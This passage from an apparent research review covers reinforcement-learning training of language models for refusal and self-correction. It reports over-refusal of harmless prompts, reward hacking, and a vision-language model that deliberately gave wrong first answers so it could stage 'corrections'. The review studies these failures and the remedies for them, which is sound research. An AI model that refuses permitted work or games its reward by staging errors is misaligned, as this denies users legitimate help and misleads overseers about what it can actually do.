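| Wavering partial recognizer | 20% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Consistent refusal | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both partial recognizers flag 60% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones as possibly harmful. The steady one refuses every prompt it flags. The wavering one refuses only a third of the prompts it flags and responds to the rest with a warning followed by a partial answer. It gets no reward for these responses, which reveal too much when the prompt is harmful and help too little when it is harmless.

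Write $h$ for the share of harmful prompts, $t$ for the fraction of them that a steady recognizer refuses, and $f$ for the fraction of harmless prompts that it refuses. It earns more than complying with everything when

$$h\,t>(1-h)\,f,$$

and more than refusing everything when

$$(1-h)(1-f)>h\,(1-t).$$

With the rates in the table, both conditions hold when between 33% and 64% of the prompts are harmful. Outside that range, one of the shortcuts earns more. But a steady recognizer that refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones always earns at least as much as one of the shortcuts. At an even mix it always earns more than both, which removes this valley.

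A model that recognizes harmful prompts but doesn't act consistently on its judgments still earns less than both shortcuts when between 47% and 60% of the prompts are harmful. In that range, recognizing harm lowers its reward because of this inconsistency.

Even with a lopsided mix of prompts, a model may be able to learn consistent refusal gradually. If 10% of prompts are harmful, a model that refuses only the most obvious cases, say 20% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, earns 0.91, slightly more than it would by complying with everything. It could then start refusing less obvious cases as it gets better at recognizing harmful prompts.

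Reward sizes can have the same effect as the mix of harmful and acceptable prompts. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt. On a sensitive but acceptable prompt, a safe response earns 0.5, and complying adds 1.0. Helping with a harmful request therefore loses 1.5 times as much reward as a needless refusal, so an even mix pushes the model toward refusing about as strongly as a mix with 60% harmful prompts would under equal rewards. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these sizes cancel and only the mix matters.

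### When the training prompts can't tell the behaviors apart

If no harmless training prompt contains the cues found in harmful ones, a model that refuses any prompt containing those cues gets as much reward as one that recognizes harm. If all the training prompts are harmful, a model that refuses everything gets full reward. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using an automatic moderation tool to score the safety of each answer. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly leveled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests.

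Kim and colleagues call this reward hacking. More specifically, it is a tie, because a consistent refuser would also have earned full reward on those prompts. To counter this, they added harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness. They compared mixes of 2,000 prompts that were 10% to 90% harmful. A larger share of harmful prompts made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe.

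The harmless prompts work best as a tie-breaker if they closely resemble the harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution but ask for different things. For example, one might ask for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion. Training on these pairs sharply lowered over-refusal while refusals of harmful prompts stayed high. The training method was self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, so the result supports the choice of data more than any claim about reinforcement learning.

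A high refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests can hide the link between refusing and recognizing harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised safety training. Both responded safely to every direct harmful request but were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim. They also refused more safe prompts, with over-refusal on XSTest rising from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

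*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded refusals of harmful prompts and penalized refusals of harmless ones by the same amount. An extra reward encouraged helpful answers to harmless prompts. The training used PPO on models that had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows the results on disguised harmful requests and, separately, on harmless look-alikes.

| Model | Harmful compliance, before → after | Harmless prompts answered, before → after |
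| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Llama 3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

Both errors became rarer in the two smaller models, while the 7-billion-parameter model became safer but somewhat less helpful. Zhang and colleagues also used only the safety reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no instruction training. It recognized harmful requests early in the run, and its over-refusal rate kept falling after that.

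These runs show no sign of a valley, but they may have started past one. The prompt told the model to assess each request's safety before answering, which Zhang and colleagues say makes correct responses more likely from the start.

### When one cue replaces another

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the shortcuts throughout training. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters that had been trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o judged the responses, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Responses with a broken format received no reward.

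Under ordinary GRPO, the model's refusals first came to depend on the formatting markers that chat software places around a user's message. After about 40 updates this dependence weakened, but over-refusal kept rising as individual words began to trigger refusals. By about update 100 the reward was close to its maximum of 1.0, which left little signal for further learning.

To suppress the word cues, Liu and colleagues identified the words in each harmful request that most affected the refusal, then had GPT-4o write harmless requests with the same words. They trained the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models on 400 harmful prompts and 220 of these harmless ones. They also trained the model to give the same safe response when it couldn't attend to the formatting markers.

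During the first 40 updates, the look-alikes limited the model's use of the word shortcut, but the model shifted to formatting cues. The formatting gap, which measures how much the model's safety depended on the markers, peaked at about 65 percentage points and fell quickly once Liu and colleagues switched on the second measure. The table gives the final results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts and three of harmless ones.

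| Training | Safe on harmful prompts | Over-refusal | Formatting gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.9% | 74.3% | 6.5 |
| Look-alikes only | 98.4% | 28.7% | 12.9 |
| Formatting measure only | 99.3% | 70.0% | 2.6 |
| Both measures | 97.1% | 31.0% | 3.6 |

Suppressing only the word cues nearly doubled the formatting gap compared with ordinary GRPO. Suppressing only the formatting cues left over-refusal almost as high as before. Suppressing both left over-refusal at 20.3% instead of 42.3% in the larger model, and at 18.7% instead of 34.0% in the smaller one. Safety on harmful prompts fell by about 4.5 points in the larger model and 1.3 in the smaller.

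These results suggest that good and bad refusal behavior could earn about the same reward in training. Ordinary GRPO could earn nearly full reward while over-refusing 74% of the time on the tests only because its training prompts rarely exposed needless refusals. The formatting markers surrounded every training prompt, so the reward was the same whether or not a refusal depended on them. The look-alikes fixed the first problem, and the second measure fixed the other.

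The four training conditions resemble the two-trait example, but the table shows the results of each kind of training, not the reward for each combination of traits. The remaining 31% over-refusal could come from a valley, too little training or too few look-alikes.

Liu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Kim and colleagues' method. It refused only 12.3% of the harmless prompts, but it responded safely to just 79.0% of the harmful ones. Neither approach came close to making both kinds of error rare.

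### When every sampled response is unsafe

Training can also fail because the model almost never produces a safe response to certain prompts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, applied GRPO to harmful prompts with a reward of either 0 or 1 for safety. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe. If a response is safe with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both kinds with probability

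$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For $p=0.01$ and $G=8$, this is about 8%. Nearly all the other groups contain only unsafe responses, so the model is on a reward plateau.

Adding an entropy bonus made the unsafe responses more varied without making them safer. Chen and colleagues prove that when the KL penalty and the entropy bonus are the only remaining forces, the best policy over a set of unsafe responses gives each one a probability proportional to

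$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H},$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the strengths of the penalty and the bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1, so $\alpha$ is one half. If one unsafe response starts out a hundred times as likely as another, it ends up ten times as likely.

The Beacon method adds supervised training on safe example responses, which gives the model safe answers to learn from even when all its own attempts are unsafe. On harmful prompts, the reward depends only on safety. On harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A needless refusal that scores 1, 0 and 1 therefore earns 0.67, instead of the 1 it would earn on safety alone. A KL penalty applied only to harmless prompts further limits how much the model's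 answers to them change.

The table shows how often two of the models responded harmfully on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and how often they refused harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Model and training | Harmful responses | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 35.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary GRPO | 27.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Beacon | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B, before | 52.3% | 0.4% |
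| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B, ordinary GRPO | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B, Beacon | 20.9% | 0.4% |

An experiment on Qwen3 8B separated the effects of Beacon's parts. Adding the safe examples raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but over-refusal also rose, from 10.2% to 14.4%. Adding the separate rewards and the KL penalty on harmless prompts then cut over-refusal to 1.2%, while the share of safe responses stayed at about 50%. The safe examples addressed the plateau, and the other two changes kept the coupling between harmful and harmless prompts from spreading refusals to the harmless ones.

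Three general-purpose remedies for groups without a signal did no better than ordinary GRPO in the same tests. Their average error rates were between 16.1% and 16.5%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary GRPO.

### The cost of considering a harmful reading

The closest hint of a valley, where making only some of the needed changes is worse than making none, comes from *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026). Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters and scored the reasoning and the final answers for harmfulness. The reasoning was usually harmless, but when it wasn't, the final answer tended to be more harmful too.

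A model might need to consider a harmful reading of a request to tell whether the request is dangerous or just ambiguous. If the model can't return to a safe answer afterwards, considering that reading lowers its reward, much as finding errors lowers the reward of a model that can't fix them. But Kim and Kumar's comparison doesn't establish this effect, because the prompts that led to harmful reasoning may have been harder. Showing the effect would require comparing rewards on the same prompts with and without harmful reasoning.

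Kim and Kumar then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward, capped at 0.3, for exploring harmful readings of the prompt in its reasoning, and another for a safe final answer. When they applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning became more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately made training stable. This would help a model cross a valley if there is one, but Kim and Kumar didn't measure whether there was.

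Other methods teach the parts of consistent refusal before reinforcement learning begins. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first uses supervised examples to teach a model to assess a request, identify and explain any harm, refuse, and suggest a safe alternative. One of the later rewards depends on whether the answer agrees with the safety judgment in the reasoning. A model prepared this way may never go through a stage where having only some of the parts lowers its reward, so its success doesn't show whether reinforcement learning alone could have combined them.

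### An experiment that would isolate a valley

None of these studies isolates a reward valley. To isolate one, researchers could use supervised training to make four versions of one model, combining weak or strong recognition with wavering or steady judgment. They would score all four versions and the two shortcuts with the reward and prompts planned for reinforcement learning. The prompts would need to include close look-alikes and varied wordings to prevent ties. Comparing the four scores with the better shortcut's score would show whether there is a valley or a misspecified reward.

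Next, researchers would run reinforcement learning separately from the better shortcut and from the version with both parts. Samples from the shortcut runs would need to include enough safe and helpful responses to rule out a plateau. If those runs stay at the shortcut while the others keep refusing consistently and get more reward, the starting point determines the outcome.

To test whether the valley is the cause, further runs could give partial answers just enough reward to remove it. In the example with an even mix, about 0.17 per partial answer would raise the wavering recognizer's reward to that of the shortcuts. If only the runs with this added reward reach consistent refusal, the low reward for partial versions blocked the others. Repeating the experiment with 10% and 50% harmful prompts would show whether a balanced mix helps a steady recognizer as much as expected from the payoffs.

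## Why does training for self-checking often fail to produce it?

Self-checking is easier to study than refusal because researchers can compare a model's answers before and after it checks them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) made this comparison in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and competition math problems. After the model answered each problem once, they told it that the solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. They used the same wording whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model had to judge for itself.

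Before any training, revising lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but made 30% of its right answers wrong. At that rate of correction, revising would have raised accuracy only if the model had made fewer than 9% of its right answers wrong.

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The table compares four sets of examples, all built from the model's own answers. The last row shows SCoRe, the reinforcement-learning method they developed afterwards.

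| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
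| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In a training set made up only of successful revisions, changing the answer is always correct. A model that imitates those examples learns to change answers without learning when to, and one model trained this way turned even more right answers into wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right made models less likely to change their answers. One model's second attempt never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The best of the four trained models gained 1.8 points between attempts.

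The model also failed to apply what it had learned to its new mistakes. During fine-tuning on the paired answers, it got better at correcting first attempts saved from the starting model, but worse at correcting its own current ones.

### Why both attempts improved together

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model practices on its own current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt alone, expecting the second attempt to improve more than the first. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

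One explanation is that a model can get full reward on the training problems either by correcting its wrong answers or by answering correctly the first time and then changing nothing. The same parameters produce both attempts, so training the second attempt to be right also makes the first one right more often. The two strategies earn the same reward, but only the habit of correcting would help on new problems, where the model can't rely on answers it learned in training.

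The tie is exact only once the model can solve the training problems on its first try. Before that, the quickest way to gain reward was to stop revising, because repeating its first answers would have raised the model's second-attempt score from 41.4% to 52.6%. Once it stops revising, the samples contain few corrections to reinforce. This part of the process resembles a reward valley, since revising without good judgment gets less reward than not revising, and good judgment adds no reward while the model never revises.

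### How SCoRe broke the tie

SCoRe trains in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to the starting model's. In the math runs, this penalty was ten times as strong as the ordinary one. Because first attempts stay at roughly their original accuracy, the model can't increase its reward by repeating its first answer, so it has to learn to correct its mistakes.

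The second stage rewards both attempts. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for their rewards, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second attempt also receives a bonus of

$$\alpha(r_2-r_1),$$

with $\alpha=10$. The bonus is positive when the model fixes a wrong answer, negative when it spoils a right one, and zero when correctness stays the same.

On math, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The trained model gained 4.4 points between attempts, whereas the starting model lost 11.2. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The trained model also had fewer wrong answers to fix, and the share it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

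The results were different for programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short tasks and tested it on another. The gain between attempts rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mostly because the share of all tasks that went from wrong to right increased from 7.9% to 15.2%.

Correcting a first attempt appears to help more than making another independent one. With a fixed total of 32 math solutions per problem, making every attempt independently and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 to correct the other half raised it by 10.5 points.

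They also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Imitating successful revisions in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

The model trained on single attempts has the best first answers, but its revisions still do harm. SCoRe's second attempts beat those first answers by 2.6 points, so correcting does score higher on new problems than answering well once. The evidence for the individual parts of SCoRe's training is weaker. On the 500-problem test, removing the bonus narrowed the gap between attempts by nine problems and removing the first stage narrowed it by eleven, and differences that small could be chance.

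### Can the bonus pay for a deliberate mistake?

Suppose that training credits the first attempt with everything the two attempts earn together. The total is

$$r_1+r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)=(1-\alpha)\,r_1+(1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

| First attempt, then second | Total | Total with $\alpha=10$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, then right | $1+\alpha$ | 11 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
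| Right, then wrong | $1-\alpha$ | −9 |

With any $\alpha$ above 1, a model that knows the answer earns more by first getting it wrong. The reward would then be misspecified, because it would favor staged corrections over real ones. (Potential-based shaping, a stricter way to add bonuses, can't change which behavior earns the most.)

In SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues avoided this by crediting each attempt only with its own immediate reward. The first attempt received $r_1$ and none of the bonus, so a deliberate error only lowered that attempt's reward, even with $\alpha=10$.

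They also tried passing some later reward back to the first attempt. If a factor $\gamma$ discounts the later reward, the first attempt is credited with

$$r_1+\gamma\big[r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)\big]=(1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

If the second attempt will be right anyway, a deliberate error on the first increases the total reward only when $\gamma\alpha>1$. The run used $\gamma=0.8$ and $\alpha=1$, so a right first answer earned 0.2 more than a wrong one. The model went back to leaving its answers unchanged and, as this predicts, did not make deliberate errors. With $\gamma=0.8$ and the usual $\alpha=10$, a right first answer would have earned 7 less than a wrong one.

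The same algebra applies to SCoRe's bonus. By the time the model writes its second attempt, $r_1$ is already fixed. After a right first answer, the second attempt earns 1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. After a wrong first answer, it earns 11 or 0. In both cases, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more without the bonus. So on average, the bonus makes the second attempt count eleven times as much, relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty, but doesn't favor fixing a wrong answer over preserving a right one. Multiplying the second attempt's reward by eleven should have the same average effect, though Kumar and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

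### A model that staged its own mistakes

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem that SCoRe's credit assignment avoids. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. The model wrote a first answer, a marker and a second answer in a single response, and training gave the whole response one reward.

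When the reward depended only on the second answer being right, the two answers stayed about equally accurate throughout training. Ding and colleagues then tried a shaped reward from earlier work, which gave 1.0 for wrong-then-right, 0.75 for right-then-right, 0 for wrong-then-wrong and −0.25 for right-then-wrong. This reward equals $r_2-0.25\,r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, so a right first answer always lowers the reward by 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can greatly amplify even this small difference.

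After about 200 updates, the model began to exploit this. In one example, it had to find the length of a line. It correctly worked out that the answer was 10 and named the matching option, B, but then gave D as its first answer and "corrected" it to B after the marker. Training became unstable and the model's reasoning got worse overall.

Ding and colleagues solved this by separating answering from correcting. In the first stage, they masked the first answer, so its tokens didn't contribute to the policy-gradient update, and used a KL penalty to keep it close to the starting model's. They kept the shaped reward, but it could now affect only how the model corrected itself. In the second stage, the first answer contributed to the update only if both answers were right or both were wrong, so a wrong first answer was never reinforced when the model went on to correct it.

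Masking doesn't help if the model never corrects anything. When Ding and colleagues added "Wait" after the answers of an existing reasoning model, 0.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.2% went from right to wrong. Even with a prompt that encouraged correction during training, fewer than 1% of rollouts went from wrong to right. So they built more examples by combining the first answer from one rollout with the second answer from another rollout on the same question. Eight rollouts give 64 combinations, and they added eight of these to the originals, preferring wrong-then-right pairs as the positive examples. They had already taught the model the two-answer format with supervised examples whose second answers came from a larger model.

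| Training | Average score on seven tests |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 62.2 |
| Supervised examples only | 63.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 16 rollouts per question | 70.7 |
| Full method | 71.7 |
| Full method without the first stage | 69.8 |
| Full method with randomly combined answers | 68.6 |
| Full method without combined answers | 67.4 |

The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only one point, though each update took 28% less time. These scores measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from correction. More direct evidence comes from the first stage, where the second answers' accuracy advantage over the first ones grew steadily.

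### A search agent that got better at guessing

Looking something up is another way to check an answer, but a search raises an agent's score only if the agent both writes a useful query and uses what it finds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search tool. When only correct answers earned reward, the agent stopped improving before it reached the score of a smaller published agent.

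Verma then gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one, and adjusted the training algorithm to keep the training signal from disappearing. The agent's score rose somewhat, but it still answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and ignored the results. In Verma's words, it improved "by guessing better, not by searching better". This was another tie, because a correct guess earned as much as a well-researched answer.

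The book gives no measurement for that claim. In a later run with only the partial-credit reward, the agent had the opposite problem, making many redundant searches before training collapsed. These runs suggest that rewarding answers gave little control over how much the agent searched.

Rewarding good search habits caused a different problem. Verma added a reward for basing the answer on retrieved text and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches, all of which applied whether or not the answer was right. By update 1,000, the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but the share of exactly right answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The fix was to multiply the added reward and penalties by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows as the answer improves.

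According to Verma, this stopped the agent from earning reward through good habits alone. But it also withholds credit from an agent that has learned to search well but still can't turn the results into answers, so it wouldn't help that agent cross a reward valley. Verma warns that the method fails when nearly every answer is wrong.

One agent did badly on questions that needed several searches because it ran out of turns, not because it had failed to learn. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 points.

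### Models that came to check themselves

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, seem to provide evidence to the contrary. Words such as "wait" became several times more frequent during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though that training rewarded outcomes and not checking (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Inherited, Not Invented*). Many people took this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its own steps.

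Reasoning models are trained in a more favorable setting than SCoRe's. A reasoning model can limit checking to places where it seems worthwhile, instead of having to revise every answer on request. Training can reinforce finding and repairing an error together if the starting model already produces some rollouts that contain both.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much the starting model matters. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, on a puzzle called Countdown. The player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times4$. Both models started with similarly low scores and received identical training, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

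Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. To test whether these behaviors caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on example solutions that showed them, using supervised learning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when the example solutions showed the behaviors but all ended in wrong answers. When the examples were the same length but filled with placeholder text, Llama reached only roughly 30% to 35%, so the extra length didn't explain the improvement.

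The result was similar with more general material. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on math documents that contained these habits, but not after the same amount of math text that mostly lacked them.

These experiments are good evidence that the starting habit matters, but checking is unusually easy to learn in Countdown. Each problem states the target, so the model can check a result with simple arithmetic, and dropping a combination that misses the target never discards a right answer. An ordinary math problem gives no such target, and a revision can make a right answer wrong. The reward valley that made checking hard to learn for SCoRe's starting model may therefore hardly exist in Countdown.

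Kou and colleagues studied 120 models and checkpoints to find where self-checking comes from, using the word "wait" as a visible sign of it. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs whose starting models almost never wrote the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a math test and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases, such as "let me check", didn't take its place.

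Models usually picked up the word from training data. Of 14 models that didn't use it before training on written-out reasoning, 13 used it afterward. The open model OLMo-3 rarely used it after ordinary pretraining, but used it about a hundred times as often after a later phase of training on selected data that included reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

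In the one exception among the 18 runs, reinforcement learning did lead the model to use the word, mostly in what looked like genuine corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the starting model's pretraining data already included such reasoning.

How often a model writes "wait" is an unreliable measure of how often it checks its work. Gandhi and colleagues observed that late in its training on Countdown, Qwen stopped commenting on its results and just tried one combination after another. A model that doesn't write "wait" may therefore still be checking. The word can also lose some of its meaning. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar word soon afterwards. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at telling solutions with an error from those without one, but it also made the model write these words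 more readily whether or not there was an error.

### Does the visible checking change answers?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of math problems. They used a language model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

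A model that is usually right should usually confirm its answer, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault by itself. The share of wrong answers it corrects is a better measure. If a model gets 80% of its first answers right and reflection adds 3 points, it has corrected a net 15% of its errors, which is close to SCoRe's rate. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there were more errors to find.

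Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after anywhere from the first to the sixth answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection. Before SCoRe, reinforcement learning similarly improved Gemini's first attempts without teaching it to correct them.

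*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even smaller benefit. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five of its failed answers after giving them, each time by changing the format. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

These studies test checks made after a complete answer, so they miss errors that a model catches while working toward that answer. If most useful checking happens during that earlier work, its benefit would appear as a better first answer.

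Checking after an answer can also help when a model has stopped too soon. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes models that reason less and check themselves less often when a prompt contains a lot of additional text. Adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to olympiad solutions written under those conditions raised accuracy for both models tested. Removing the additional text before the models continued raised accuracy further, even though the solutions were the same.

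## How can training find behavior the model almost never shows?

In the studies of self-checking, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened habits the starting model already had. An optimizer can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts, so some rollouts have to contain the whole combination of behaviors before the optimizer can favor it over a shortcut. Producing such rollouts is a problem of exploration, which in reinforcement learning means trying things the current policy rarely does.

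### Goals that mislead the search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that scoring progress toward a goal can itself keep a search from reaching the goal, a problem they called deception. In one test, evolution has to produce a program that steers a robot through a maze with a dead end close to the goal. If the score is closeness to the goal, the robots get stuck in the dead end because the way out is a reward valley, where a robot has to move away from the goal and score lower before it can reach it.

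Novelty search rewards a robot for reaching parts of the maze that earlier robots haven't reached, and uses the goal only to decide when to stop. It solves the maze significantly more often than a search that rewards closeness to the goal. But a maze has a limited number of places to visit, whereas text can be new in endless ways that bring it no closer to the intended behavior. A novelty reward for a language model would have to ignore most of these differences, for example by recording only whether the model checks its draft and whether it revises it.

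*Go-Explore* (2019) addresses games in which random play almost never finds a reward. Its algorithm keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without trying anything new on the way, and then explores from there. An agent that experiments all the time tends to go off course before it gets back to a promising situation.

In *First return, then explore* (2020), Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million points in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers first had to fix a bug in the game that turned a score above one million into a reward of minus one million. No earlier algorithm had scored high enough to expose it. One version of Go-Explore also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, since losing a life carried no penalty, so the researchers ended its games at the first death.

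Yang and colleagues point out that a language model's state at any moment consists only of the prompt and the text so far. A developer can therefore easily return to a promising partial response by copying it into the context and having the model continue from there.

### Does training go beyond what the starting model can do?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores each answer. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the math benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training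 makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long. The researchers periodically replaced the frozen model in the KL penalty with the current one, so that the penalty didn't keep pulling the model back toward the original. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the researchers reported sustained gains on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

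*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested the ProRL models with at least 1,024 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model did.

| Task | Attempts per question | Starting model | ProRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard graph coloring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph coloring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
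| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On three other puzzle tasks, the first ProRL version stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Long training can therefore enable a model to solve new problems, but here the model lost more than three times as many as it gained.

### What pass@k can and can't show

A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so in a strict sense training can't add new ones. The dispute is about which responses appear in a feasible number of samples. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If it solves the problem after training, it may have already been producing the solution, but rarely.

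Training can also miss a behavior even when pass@k is high. If a model shows the behavior in one of 1,000 responses to a prompt, its pass@1024 is about 64%, but a training run may sample only 100 to 200 responses to that prompt, and the behavior may not appear in any of them.

A right answer can also be a lucky guess. To check, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that the starting model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain most of the model's successes on these problems. In programming, guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

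For a behavior with several parts, the grader has to recognize the whole combination. If it checks only the final answer, a model could pass in all 256 samples without once finding and repairing an error. Pass@k, which counts a success if any of k samples succeeds, is the wrong target for honesty or refusal, because users need the intended behavior every time. For these behaviors, a rise from 12% to 96% on the first attempt would be a great success, even if the starting model would have succeeded at least once in 2,048 tries.

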